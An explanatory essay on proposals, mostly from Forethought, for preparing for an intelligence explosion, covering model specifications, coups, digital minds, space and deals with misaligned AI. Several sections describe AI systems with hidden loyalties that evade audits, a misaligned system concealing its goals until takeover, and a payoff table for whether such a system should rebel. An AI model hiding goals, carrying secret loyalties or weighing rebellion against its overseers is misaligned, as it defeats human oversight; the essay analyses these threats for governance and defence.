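Some developers publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their AI systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to settle difficult cases before they arise. For example, if a developer tells a model to obey both the American constitution and the president, how sure must the model be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses?

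Good answers could help with several problems. A model that refuses to help anyone seize power makes a coup harder. Governments might also reach treaties more easily if they could verify that each other's systems followed a published specification, since they could better predict what those systems would do.

*Concrete projects* recommends an independent testing organisation that would compare a model's behaviour with its developer's published promises, using realistic situations such as long conversations or several AI systems working together. The organisation would also judge whether the promises were good, because a model could follow a bad specification perfectly.

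One test Forethought suggests is to keep a scenario the same but swap the company or political party involved. If a model is more forgiving when its own developer is at fault, it is biased. To test for flattery, the tester can ask for a judgement when one answer would please the user, then change the scenario so that the opposite answer would. Journalists could publish the results, which would give developers a reason to improve them.

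The conspiracy experiments provide some evidence that developers can make models less likely to promote conspiracy theories. The ordinary version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to, but the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. That result covers only one kind of request, and a determined user could switch to a model that would comply.

Developers might also train models to pass the tests without changing how they behave elsewhere. Forethought suggests varying the tests to make this harder. Agreeing on a single specification is also risky, because a mistake in it would affect many systems at once. *Concrete projects* therefore recommends that researchers study what happens when every model follows the same rule, as well as when only some do.

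### Teaching AI to do macrostrategy

AI could eventually take over some of the research on what to prepare for. *Concrete projects* suggests ways to make AI competent at macrostrategy perhaps three to six months earlier. Such systems could design institutions for digital minds, investigate new technological dangers or find important ideas that people have missed.

Training models in strategy and philosophy is hard because there is rarely a correct answer to check against. Developers can't test whether a strategy was wise by rerunning history, the way they can test a program by running it. The usual alternative is to train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, but Dickens's worry about judging philosophy applies to strategy too. The text that models learn from also contains few examples of excellent work in either field.

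Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have started to fill this gap with a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people. *Concrete projects* estimates that training would need dozens of times as many ratings and suggests paying people such as philosophy graduate students to provide them. Benchmarks could then test whether a model reasons well or merely agrees with the user and avoids taboo conclusions.

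A larger dataset won't help much if the raters reward the wrong things. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were more persuaded by conversations with more claims, accurate or not. If raters of strategic arguments react the same way, they could train a model to overwhelm its readers with claims. It would make sense to start with small, carefully checked datasets and have raters examine arguments for hidden flaws before paying for much larger ones.

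*Concrete projects* also recommends preparing to use good models once they exist, by reserving computing power, training people to manage AI researchers and being willing to spend well over $100 million on running the models. The reserved computing power could go to waste if the models turned out to be bad at strategy. If they were good at it, they would also be useful to people seeking power, which is a reason to decide early who should have access.

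### AI for civil servants

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. They want governments to revise or waive the rules that make this difficult, and to negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies in advance. They also want governments to train staff before a crisis, pay technical experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

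An official with better AI tools could read a thousand public comments on a new rule or quickly test a lobbyist's argument. But an official who can't tell when the AI is wrong might make worse decisions, and make them faster. Waiving security rules could also expose secrets. Training and secure systems therefore need to come before wide access, even if that delays the benefits.

Giving AI to governments can be dangerous even when it works well. In another paper on Forethought's *Our research* page, Stefan Torges warns that governments will use advanced AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where their powers are already least checked. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, there may be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. He proposes laws on how governments use AI, oversight by other branches, and model specifications written for official systems.

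The case for giving governments access to AI is much stronger when AI advises officials than when it replaces them, because a civil servant who uses AI to analyse a policy can still refuse to carry it out. Access for courts, legislatures and auditors deserves at least as much attention as access for ministries, because without it these bodies will struggle to oversee a government that works much faster than they do.

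### Agreed trigger points

Even with good advice, officials may not know when to treat the situation as an emergency. If each advance in AI is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. An agreed trigger would create such a moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI doing 50% of machine-learning researchers' work.

That trigger is harder to define than it looks. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours planning experiments and interpreting results. AI then takes over the coding, and she spends all 40 hours on the other tasks. The trigger has been reached if it is measured by her old tasks, because AI now does half of them. But a survey of her current working week would find that she does everything herself.

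Measures of output can mislead too, as with the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. An agreement would need to set a list of tasks in advance and have outsiders regularly test AI on them. It should probably use several indicators, since any one could fail.

AI companies hold most of the evidence, and they would have a reason to report a lower figure if reaching the trigger brought new restrictions. A trigger set too low could cause a false alarm and make people ignore the next alarm, while one set too high might be reached only after the important decisions had been made. A sensible compromise would be several trigger levels, with the first requiring only more reporting and later ones requiring burdensome action.

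Governments also need to agree in advance on how they will respond when an intelligence explosion begins. Announcing that it has begun would achieve little if officials only then started working out what to do.

### A coalition of AI researchers

AI researchers could respond to some warning signs without waiting for a government. *Concrete projects* turns MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea of a "union of concerned computer scientists" into a plan for an informal coalition. Its members would make individual pledges, which could avoid antitrust problems.

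The coalition's red lines could be modest enough for most researchers to accept. For example, members might work on a government AI project only if its models had to follow American law and refuse to help with blatant power grabs, and if outsiders could verify this. The coalition could also advise whistleblowers and collect information that individual employees would be afraid to publish. Its existence might make companies more careful even if the coalition never called a boycott.

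A single resignation usually changes little, so each researcher has a reason to wait for others. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and could easily replace 20 of them but not 200. Each could promise to leave if at least 199 colleagues made the same promise, so nobody would give up a well-paid job for a protest too small to work.

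Researchers can apply pressure in other ways, including open letters like *Pacing the Frontier*, but a letter has less force than a coalition's credible threat to stop work. That threat is credible only if the coalition's members agree on what counts as crossing a red line. A company would probably deny crossing one, and the people best placed to know might be bound by confidentiality agreements. The coalition would need a trusted way to settle such disputes before asking anyone to resign.

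*Concrete projects* warns that the coalition could backfire or drift from its original purpose. If it took positions on unrelated political issues, for instance, many researchers would leave. A failed boycott could be worse than none, because the most conscientious researchers would have quit and their replacements might be less willing to object next time.

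## Preparation for particular problems: power, digital minds and space

Good advice and forecasts won't solve every problem. A president with an excellent AI adviser could still use an army of robots against parliament, and better forecasts wouldn't determine who owns an asteroid. Forethought's researchers have therefore made more specific proposals on concentrated power, digital minds, outer space and deals with AI systems that may be misaligned.

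### How a few people could seize power

Taking or keeping power normally requires many helpers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and suppress uprisings, and these supporters can desert or overthrow them. Stefan Torges gives a recent example in Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. He thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse.

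Needing helpers also makes a plot harder to hide. If each person who joins has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, compared with about 90% for a plot that needs ten.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could reduce the number of people needed:

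- Political or military leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project secretly builds loyalty to himself into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few senior people have exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

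MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider outside attackers. A hacker who breaks into an automated army could take command of it, whereas most weapons can only destroy an enemy's forces. If robots could build factories very quickly, a leading company might build its own army from scratch.

Torges thinks bureaucracy has held leaders back because an order must pass through many people before it is carried out. AI systems could carry out an order everywhere at once. They could also search vast amounts of personal data for grounds to prosecute political opponents.

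Early action matters partly because, if the leaders of a coup controlled superintelligence, nobody else could use it to undo the coup. It also matters because governments are already buying AI systems, and developers are already writing the specifications that determine what those systems refuse to do. Adding safeguards before a contract is signed is easier than removing a power that a president is already using.

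### Safeguards in companies and governments

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to adopt and enforce rules against misuse. These rules have to apply to the projects' leaders too, because rules for ordinary users won't stop a chief executive who can privately order a version of the model without safeguards.

They also want audits for secret loyalties, but these are hard to do well. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already give openly available models hidden loyalties that escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior was noticed, but someone who planted a loyalty as part of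 a plot would try to hide it.

A secret loyalty must benefit somebody in particular, which gives auditors one advantage. As in the tests for political bias, they could make the same request on behalf of 50 different politicians and compare the responses. This test would miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret password, so auditors also need access to the training data and the model's internal workings.

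Another proposal is to share the most capable systems among several parties, so that no small group has superhuman help that everyone else lacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

Governments could apply the same principle by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding a loyalty in its systems. An army that buys all its robots from one supplier then has a 5% chance of falling under a plotter's control. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, and a coup needs two-thirds of them, the chance falls to about 0.7%. The benefit shrinks if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, since a loyalty hidden in that model could spread to every robot. It disappears if the plotter is the president and all three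 suppliers have built robots that obey presidential orders.

Torges's proposals address that case more directly. He suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and making weapons inoperable in certain places. He also wants detailed logs of government AI use, automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees, and better protection for officials who take secrets to Congress. AI could make some of this oversight easier, because many systems reason in writing, which leaves records that other systems can check.

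A government might instead build superintelligence itself. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill recommends Intelsat as a model for doing this internationally. Intelsat, led by the United States, built the first global network of communications satellites under agreements that were explicitly temporary. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join, and he wants major new AI institutions to expire unless governments renew them. But an expiry date is a weaker safeguard for superintelligence than for satellites, because whoever ran the project might be powerful enough by then to ignore it.

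### What exists in 2026, and what it might cost

Most of these safeguards are still proposals. Torges reports that the United States has an executive order requiring government AI systems to be truthful and politically neutral. The only rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI, but the military has reportedly already used Anthropic's Claude in the Maduro raid in Venezuela and to help choose targets in Iran. AI companies often can't check how governments use their models, since many contracts forbid them to keep any data.

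Torges is nevertheless fairly optimistic about Congress. A conflict between Anthropic and the department drew lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance, and members can attach new rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. He considers the risk from government misuse about as important as misalignment and says far fewer people work on it.

The most serious objection is that safeguards could slow down a democracy while a dictatorship moves ahead. Torges accepts this and prefers measures that barely reduce military strength. Some of his proposals meet that standard. For example, a rule that stops armed drones from working in the capital without a court's approval would hardly weaken an army fighting abroad. Requiring several people to authorise every shot might get soldiers killed in war, so it makes more sense for domestic operations.

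Preventing coups could also make AI takeover less likely, because a plotter who hands an army over to AI leaves few people to notice if the systems are pursuing their own goals.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their societies even if nobody plots against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider how this might happen if governments, economies and cultures no longer need human participation. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, people voluntarily hand one task after another to more competent AI systems, and these changes together reduce human influence.

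A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does the work and a few companies pay nearly all the tax, the government has a stronger reason to please those companies. Citizens can still vote, but if the government ignores the result, strikes and tax revolts no longer give them any leverage.

Economic growth could shift power between countries in much the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's. The effect is larger if growth keeps accelerating. In their invented example, two economies follow the same path, but one starts a step ahead:

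size of the leader ÷ size of the follower = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though its only advantage was starting earlier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that competition could push people into handing over tasks to AI whether or not it benefits them in the long run. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the staff and customers of both would prefer to live in a society that people still run. This is their reply to the objection that it is odd to call the handover a problem if people choose it because AI does the tasks better. The reply is good for companies and armies but less convincing for parliaments, which have no competitors that could replace them for debating slowly.

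The proposed remedies are less developed than the ones for coups. A reader of MacAskill's post points out that many people own investments and could live on those when their labour is worthless. The reader also mentions a Foresight Institute idea for public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and automated factories and pay every citizen a dividend. Such funds would help with poverty, since MacAskill and Moorhouse note that wealth is distributed much less equally than income. They would do less to protect citizens' influence, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could cut the dividend.

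Torges suggests building tools that help citizens organise, such as secure communication and ways to prove who wrote a document. He thinks these would do little against a sudden military takeover but could matter a lot if leaders slowly weaken the checks on their power. The tools have to be built while citizens still have enough influence to defend their right to use them.

### What could go wrong with digital minds

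Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so companies will probably create vast numbers of these systems without knowing whether they can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face opposing incentives. Customers will want companions and assistants that seem human, which gives companies a reason to build systems that act as if they have feelings. But owners will want to avoid awkward questions, which gives them a reason to train the systems to enjoy serving people or to deny having any interests.

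Developers may be tempted to train an AI system to deny that it suffers, or to train an AI companion to say that it is lonely. After such training, the system's statements are almost no evidence of what it feels. Society could therefore make serious mistakes, either by ignoring real suffering or by sacrificing human interests for machines that feel nothing.

Digital minds also raise questions that lawmakers never had to answer for people and animals. If someone copies a digital mind a thousand times, do the copies' interests count a thousand times? Has a digital mind died if its owner deletes it but keeps a backup? A criminal might also blackmail someone by threatening to torture a simulation of their child.

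The main argument for acting early is that the first legal decisions about AI could set lasting precedents. MacAskill expects AI systems to get some legal rights fairly soon for purely commercial reasons, much as companies can already sign contracts. He also thinks that nearly all future beings will very likely be digital. A court ruling or law on a narrow question about payments or liability might therefore shape how society treats most of the minds that ever exist. Precedents can change, but owners who had built an industry on unpaid digital labour would resist.

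### Rights and design standards

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They also suggest a right to leave some situations permanently, which is harder to guarantee for software than for people. Suppose a digital worker refuses to continue. Its owner could end the session, load a copy saved an hour earlier and give it the same task. The copy would not remember refusing, and the owner could repeat this indefinitely. The right would have to forbid reloading minds that object to being reloaded. The law would also have to say which earlier copies the ban covers, since the owner could claim that the copy it loaded had never objected.

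Their warning that rights could make AI takeover easier applies much more to some rights than to others.

| Right | What it could do for a digital mind | How much it could help a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exit | Let it escape unbearable conditions | Very little, since leaving gives it no control over anything |
| Protection from torture | Stop people from hurting it for profit or blackmail | Very little |
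| Contracts and lawsuits | Let it enforce promises and claim compensation | Some, since it could hire people and other AI systems |
| Property and wages | Let it benefit from its own work | More, since it could buy computing power, companies or influence |
| Voting | Give it political representation | A great deal, since it could multiply its votes by copying itself |

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a voting rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. If a thousand instances doubled in number every day, there would be about a billion after 20 days.

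Property is more difficult because it could also give AI systems a peaceful alternative to seizing power. In an article on Forethought's site, Finnveden makes the related point that AI systems that absorb a sense of justice and later take control anyway might treat humans better if humans had taken their welfare seriously. A reasonable compromise would be to let AI systems own limited amounts of property, with public accounts, and to raise the limits as evidence about their behaviour improves, while exit and protection from torture don't require such caution.

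Design standards for digital minds would apply before the minds are created. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also consider banning some designs, including simulations of living people who haven't consented.

### Acting without knowing what is conscious

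One objection is that this is premature. If nobody can tell which systems are conscious, a law could impose heavy burdens to protect things that have no interests. It could also stop researchers from using some of the methods that keep AI under control. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that rules can be made before there is agreement about consciousness, and that research into which rights would be desirable matters more at present than campaigning for any of them.

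That answer only partly succeeds, because a standard for "sentient" minds requires somebody to decide which minds are sentient. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the standard to every system with certain observable features, such as lasting memories and stable preferences, but developers might then remove those features to escape the rules. Research is cheap enough to justify despite this problem, but a broad law on digital rights would be hard to justify today.

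Little practical work seems to have followed. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that almost nobody had tried to think through what legal protections for digital people would look like, and Dickens has described Anthropic's work on AI welfare as part of a weak effort. MacAskill lists the subject as a priority, but none of the eight projects that his organisation, Forethought, recommended in 2026 is mainly about digital rights.

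### Why anyone would prepare for space

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI and robots made it profitable to use the rest, industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. The first company or country to build such industry might become far more powerful than everyone else without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. They compare this with Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still benefits from that land.

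The stakes could be even higher for other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first arrivals could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of whether defending is easier, though. They argue that it is mainly because attacking across vast distances would take a lot of resources and a defender's dust cloud could destroy fast-moving ships.

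A newer Forethought paper by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse examines whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of space, perhaps by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites or by using weapons in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets at launch. Their personal estimates are about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

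### Proposed space rules and the 2027 treaty

MacAskill wants governments to agree that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids companies and countries from keeping whatever they seize in space. He also wants a fairer way of dividing resources to be ready in case the treaty breaks down because space becomes too valuable. He and Moorhouse suggest several possible restrictions, including a ban on owning space resources, UN approval for each claim, and a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest allowing missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international consent. Governments might accept this restriction without much argument, because hardly anyone in space law is thinking about such missions.

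The 1% trigger is attractive because a country gives up nothing until space becomes valuable. But an economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of Earth's output to more than 100% in seven years if Earth's output stayed the same. Enforcement would have to be ready well before the trigger, because the leader might soon be too strong for anyone to restrain. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best argument for a treaty is that making such grabs clearly illegal would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

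Enforcement is harder still beyond the Solar System. In another paper for Forethought, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose that every interstellar probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". It would enforce a short universal code, keep enough power to overrule the settlers and copy itself into every probe they sent onwards. This arrangement would stop distant colonies from starting wars or causing enormous suffering. It would also lock in the code and put every colony under surveillance, and identical nightwatchmen could all fail in the same way. Given these drawbacks, postponing interstellar missions looks much better than writing the code today.

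The treaty opportunity that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected around 2027 is uncertain. They cite a UN "non-paper", an informal document that doesn't commit any government to anything, about a proposed conference called UNISPACE IV. The conference could end without a treaty, and 2027 is only months away. Before paying anyone to influence the terms, a donor should look for a draft text or at least a formal decision to negotiate one. Without either, a major treaty in 2027 is unlikely, although governments could still agree on smaller questions such as asteroid mining.

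In 2026 Forethought also ran a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars, and has suggested founding a think tank to study how AI and space affect each other. It reports that the space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small organisation might have some influence.

Forethought itself raises the main objection, which is that space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion, when AI could do most of the thinking. It is therefore much less confident that space governance matters now than it is about its other recommended projects. Even orbital data centres, which several companies are planning, are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, according to a Forethought study by Parrack and Moorhouse.

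It replies that cheaper rocket launches make this an unusually influential time, and that research could settle whether early work is worthwhile. That justifies having a few scholars who know space law and could advise on a real negotiation, but not a large campaign, especially while the evidence for a treaty is so weak.

### Deals with AI systems that may be misaligned

AI developers may build a misaligned system that is very capable, but not quite capable enough to take over. It might hide its real goals and wait. If nobody discovers the problem, its more powerful successors might take over.

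A deal would give the system a better option than waiting. Humans would offer it something it wants, such as money or computing power for its own harmless purposes. In return, it would reveal that it is misaligned and help researchers detect and fix the same problem in other systems. The reward should depend on evidence that researchers can check, because otherwise a system might falsely confess to collect it.

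Such deals are time-sensitive because only a system with a poor chance of taking over has much reason to accept one. A more capable successor would demand more, and a superintelligent one might not need to bargain.

Its attitude to risk also affects what it would accept. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, another paper from Forethought, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of winning everything. They argue that an aligned system with this trait would still be useful.

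The calculation resembles the one for two countries racing to superintelligence. Let p be the system's chance of a successful rebellion, which would give it all resources. Let q be the chance that humans keep their promise to give it a share s. The system gets nothing if the rebellion fails or humans break the promise. If the value it places on resources is proportional to their square root, the deal is better when q × √s is greater than p, which means s must be greater than (p/q)². A system that values resources linearly needs a share greater than p/q. The table assumes that p is 10%.

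| Chance that humans keep their promise | Least a risk-averse system should accept | Least a linear system should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | No deal | No deal |

These are shares of all resources, so even 1.2% is an enormous amount. Stronger risk aversion would make the required share much smaller. A system that valued resources at their tenth root, and saw a 50% chance that humans would keep their promise, should accept about one ten-millionth of the total. But no amount of risk aversion helps in the last row, because if humans are no more likely to keep their promise than the rebellion is to succeed, even a promise of everything is no better than rebelling.

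Credibility is therefore the main obstacle, and an AI system has good reasons to doubt a human promise. It can't sue if the developer refuses to pay, and once it has confessed, the developer no longer needs to keep the promise. A later government might cancel the payment. The offer might also be a test, since developers often put models in invented situations to see how they behave.

Forethought has proposed an independent organisation to broker these deals. It could hold the money, so that payment would not depend on a developer's goodwill. Legal rights for AI systems to own property and make contracts would also help, so people who care only about human safety have a reason to support some digital rights. The proposal still needs a way to persuade an AI system that the broker is real, because a developer running a test could invent one.

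Developers may be able to train a system to be risk-averse even if they can't train it to be aligned. Finnveden's work on backup plans for Forethought relies on a similar idea, that training might fail to make a model accept human correction and still change simpler traits. But he also warns that training may not carry over to strange situations in which humans no longer have full control. A system might turn down every risky bet worth $100 in training and still gamble when it has a real chance to rule the world. Thornley and MacAskill are only cautiously optimistic about the training methods they sketch, and a developer would be unwise to relax other safeguards because a model seems risk-averse.

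Developers can start building credibility with much weaker systems. They could make small promises to current models, such as donating money to a charity the model chooses, and publish proof that they kept them. Later models would probably learn about those promises from their training data. A long public record would give these models some reason to believe a larger offer, and a developer that began making promises only in an emergency would have no such record.

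## A separate cause, or a change to every cause

Brokering deals with AI systems takes different skills from drafting rules for asteroids, and probably different employers and funders. Effective altruists who want both done have to decide whether to treat preparation as one cause, as several separate causes, or as a set of predictions that people in every existing cause should act on, including those who hand out malaria nets.

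MacAskill supports all three in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He writes of a single "mission" for the movement, which suggests one cause. He then lists the new areas separately, beside factory farming and biorisk. Later he warns that people get confused when they think of AI as a cause area instead of as "a certain set of predictions about the world" with implications for most things they might care about.

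His three views are consistent, because a mission can include several causes and also change how people pursue older ones. But a funder who accepts the mission still doesn't know how many budgets to set up.

Readers of *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* disagreed about how to divide AI work into causes. Ord replied that AI now affects how people should pursue many causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and that effective altruism also needs several distinct areas of AI work. A reader posting as zdgroff agreed that some of the AI areas deserve to be causes, but pointed out that the same reasoning would split animal work into farmed vertebrates, invertebrates and wild animals. This reader would perhaps settle for four causes: poverty, animals, AI takeover and post-AGI governance. RobertM noted that many of MacAskill's areas already have a few people working on them under the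 name of AI safety. He works on AI for better reasoning mainly to make humanity more likely to survive the transition, rather than to improve the world that follows, so the same project can belong to two causes depending on why someone does it.

### What the choice affects

A single fund for preparation could move money quickly between fields. If hopes for a space treaty in 2027 fade, for example, its manager could spend more on testing AI character. But the manager would have to judge both space law and research on consciousness, and might come to favour whichever field produces the most applications. Separate funds would allow more expertise, although a field with three researchers has little need for its own grantmaker. If preparation is only a set of predictions, it needs no new budget, and existing funders, such as those in global health, would change what they pay for.

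Money may not be the scarcest resource. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied to MacAskill in October 2025 that his team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. A new fund would achieve little without people who can run projects.

Training those people takes time. MacAskill assumes that a typical university group member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. He thinks this delay favours the newer areas, because many of them will still matter after it is too late to affect alignment. The best counterargument he has heard is that student AI safety groups are growing fast, and a general effective altruism group would miss out on that growth. He would like universities to have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on preparedness. Another reader,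 Chris Leong, suggests splitting the introductory course in two, because some students will resent too much material on AI and others will resent studying questions that AI may soon make redundant.

The classification also affects recruitment. A reader posting as cb accepts that digital minds, AI character and macrostrategy are about as important as AI safety, but would not send the next recruit into them, because mentors and feedback are even scarcer there. Newcomers could easily do nothing useful, or do harm by setting a young field on the wrong course. The few who are wise enough for the work would also be valuable in AI safety. Some parts of preparation can't yet absorb new people, which is a good reason not to treat it as one large cause with a recruitment target.

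If every cause merely updated its own plans, nobody would be responsible for digital minds or claims on other star systems, because no older cause includes them. Separate causes leave different gaps. Global health specialists might assume that AI specialists are working out how poor countries will share in AI's benefits, while the AI specialists assume that global health specialists are doing it. The best argument for a single label is that someone would then have the job of noticing such gaps. A few people could do that job without controlling the whole budget.

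### Acting as if AI were not coming

In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (January 2025), Tobias Häberli argued for changing every cause. He saw effective altruists dividing into those who worked on AI safety because they expected transformative AI, and those who worked on other causes while "implicitly acting as if transformative AI is not coming". He acknowledged that many in the second group do expect it but lack the skills or opportunity to work on it.

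He wants people in every cause to assume that AI will probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years and to ask whether their projects would still make sense. Each cause would build the answer into its theory of change, the steps that lead from a project's activities to its benefits. Projects that would no longer make sense are unlikely to be the best use of money. He is not proposing that everyone move into AI safety.

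One reply gives reasons to doubt the premise. Clever people have made confident predictions that turned out wrong, as Paul Ehrlich did in *The Population Bomb*, and early worries about runaway nanotechnology came to little. Effective altruists may also find it risky for their reputation or funding to question short timelines. Häberli answered that he was relying on the more limited claim that AI will change the world significantly fairly soon, not on the arrival of superintelligence.

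Another reply comes from a student who puts the chance of transformative AI at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. The student is willing to give up a quarter of their possible impact by betting that it will arrive late, and would switch to AI safety if, for example, even conservative forecasters came to expect AGI before 2040. This is a reasonable way to work on another cause, because the student has stated the bet and what would change it. Häberli's criticism applies to people who have made the same bet without noticing.

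His proposal also depends on forecasts that most specialists can't produce. A third reply points out that someone working in global health can't be expected to predict how the whole world will change, and calls for shared, detailed models of AI's effects. It then applies the idea to several causes. Climate specialists would give more weight to adaptation and less to cutting emissions. People working on nuclear risk would put less effort into large arsenal reductions, which take decades, and more into preventing war in the next few years. Pandemic specialists would favour early warning over germicidal ultraviolet light, which might take too long to become common.

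MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend installing that light to prepare for AI-designed pathogens, so two people can take AI seriously and still disagree about what to install. Someone has to study such disagreements across all causes at once, and this work is called macrostrategy. Changing every cause therefore requires at least one small new cause to make the predictions that the others use.

### Judging a movement by its results

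MacAskill also argues that effective altruism is "intellectually adrift" and that the new areas would revive it. Nick Laing made the most popular objection in the discussion of *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He liked the mission but thought that people should judge a movement by the good it does, and that it doesn't need a steady supply of new ideas. By that measure, he thought effective altruism was doing well. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. He added that most of the largest charities are over 50 years old, and that people who move on too quickly give up influence they spent years earning.

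MacAskill replied that he doesn't value intellectual progress for its own sake. Effective altruists try to do the most good, and doing a lot of good can fall well short of that if the best opportunities are far better than the rest. He thinks the next two decades will probably bring more change than the last couple of centuries did, so he would be surprised if the priorities people chose beforehand stayed right throughout. He is confident that at least some of the new areas will prove worthwhile. He also warns that movements get stuck on old positions, citing environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power.

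His answer is a convincing reason to keep looking for better causes, but not a reason for an experienced malaria researcher to leave her field. Laing's successes are evidence of what people can achieve in established fields, and the new areas have nothing comparable yet. If a researcher would do 10 units of good a year in her own field, and in a new one has a 10% chance of doing 50 and a 90% chance of doing none, she should stay. A philosophy graduate with no established career gives up much less by trying, and Laing himself thought that philosophers and AI practitioners might find the move fairly easy.

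Other readers worried about who would shape the new fields. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, thinks effective altruists tend to see problems in terms of individuals and consequences, and may miss how cultures and institutions change. He would not choose to double the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers thought that way. Wei Dai feared that people whose income and status depended on having solutions would become overconfident about them. MacAskill replied that effective altruism should not be the only hub for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it, much as almost nobody else worked on alignment in its early days.

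The comparison with alignment is a reason to start, but it doesn't address Raymond D's concern about an unbalanced start. Funders could reduce that risk by paying historians, lawyers and political scientists who have no connection to effective altruism. This is easier if they fund each problem separately, because a scholar of military coups may be happy to study how AI changes coups without joining a broader mission.

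### Global health with a shorter horizon

For a global health programme, taking AI seriously can be as simple as recalculating how long its benefits will last. Suppose that a programme does one unit of good a year for 20 years, unless transformative AI makes it redundant by doing the same job better and more cheaply. Give AI a 20% chance of arriving at the end of year 5, a 30% chance at the end of year 10, and a 50% chance of not arriving within the 20 years. The expected years of benefit are:

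(0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.5 × 20) = 14

A funder who ignored AI would count 20 years and overstate the benefit by about 40%. Whether this matters depends on what else the funder could support. A second programme might do three units of good a year for only five years, or 15 in total. It would look worse than the first programme if the funder ignored AI, but better once the funder took these probabilities into account.

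| Chance AI arrives at end of year 5 | Chance it arrives at end of year 10 | Expected good from the 20-year programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 20-year programme |
| 10% | 20% | 16.5 | 20-year programme |
| 20% | 30% | 14 | Five-year programme |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | Five-year programme |

The choice depends on when useful AI reaches the people the programme serves. If AI reached them five years after arriving elsewhere, the 20-year programme would run until year 10 or year 15 in the scenarios where AI comes. Its expected benefit would rise from 14 units to 16.5, and it would be the better choice again. A funder therefore needs to forecast how quickly clinics in rural Uganda will get new technology, as well as how quickly Californian laboratories will progress.

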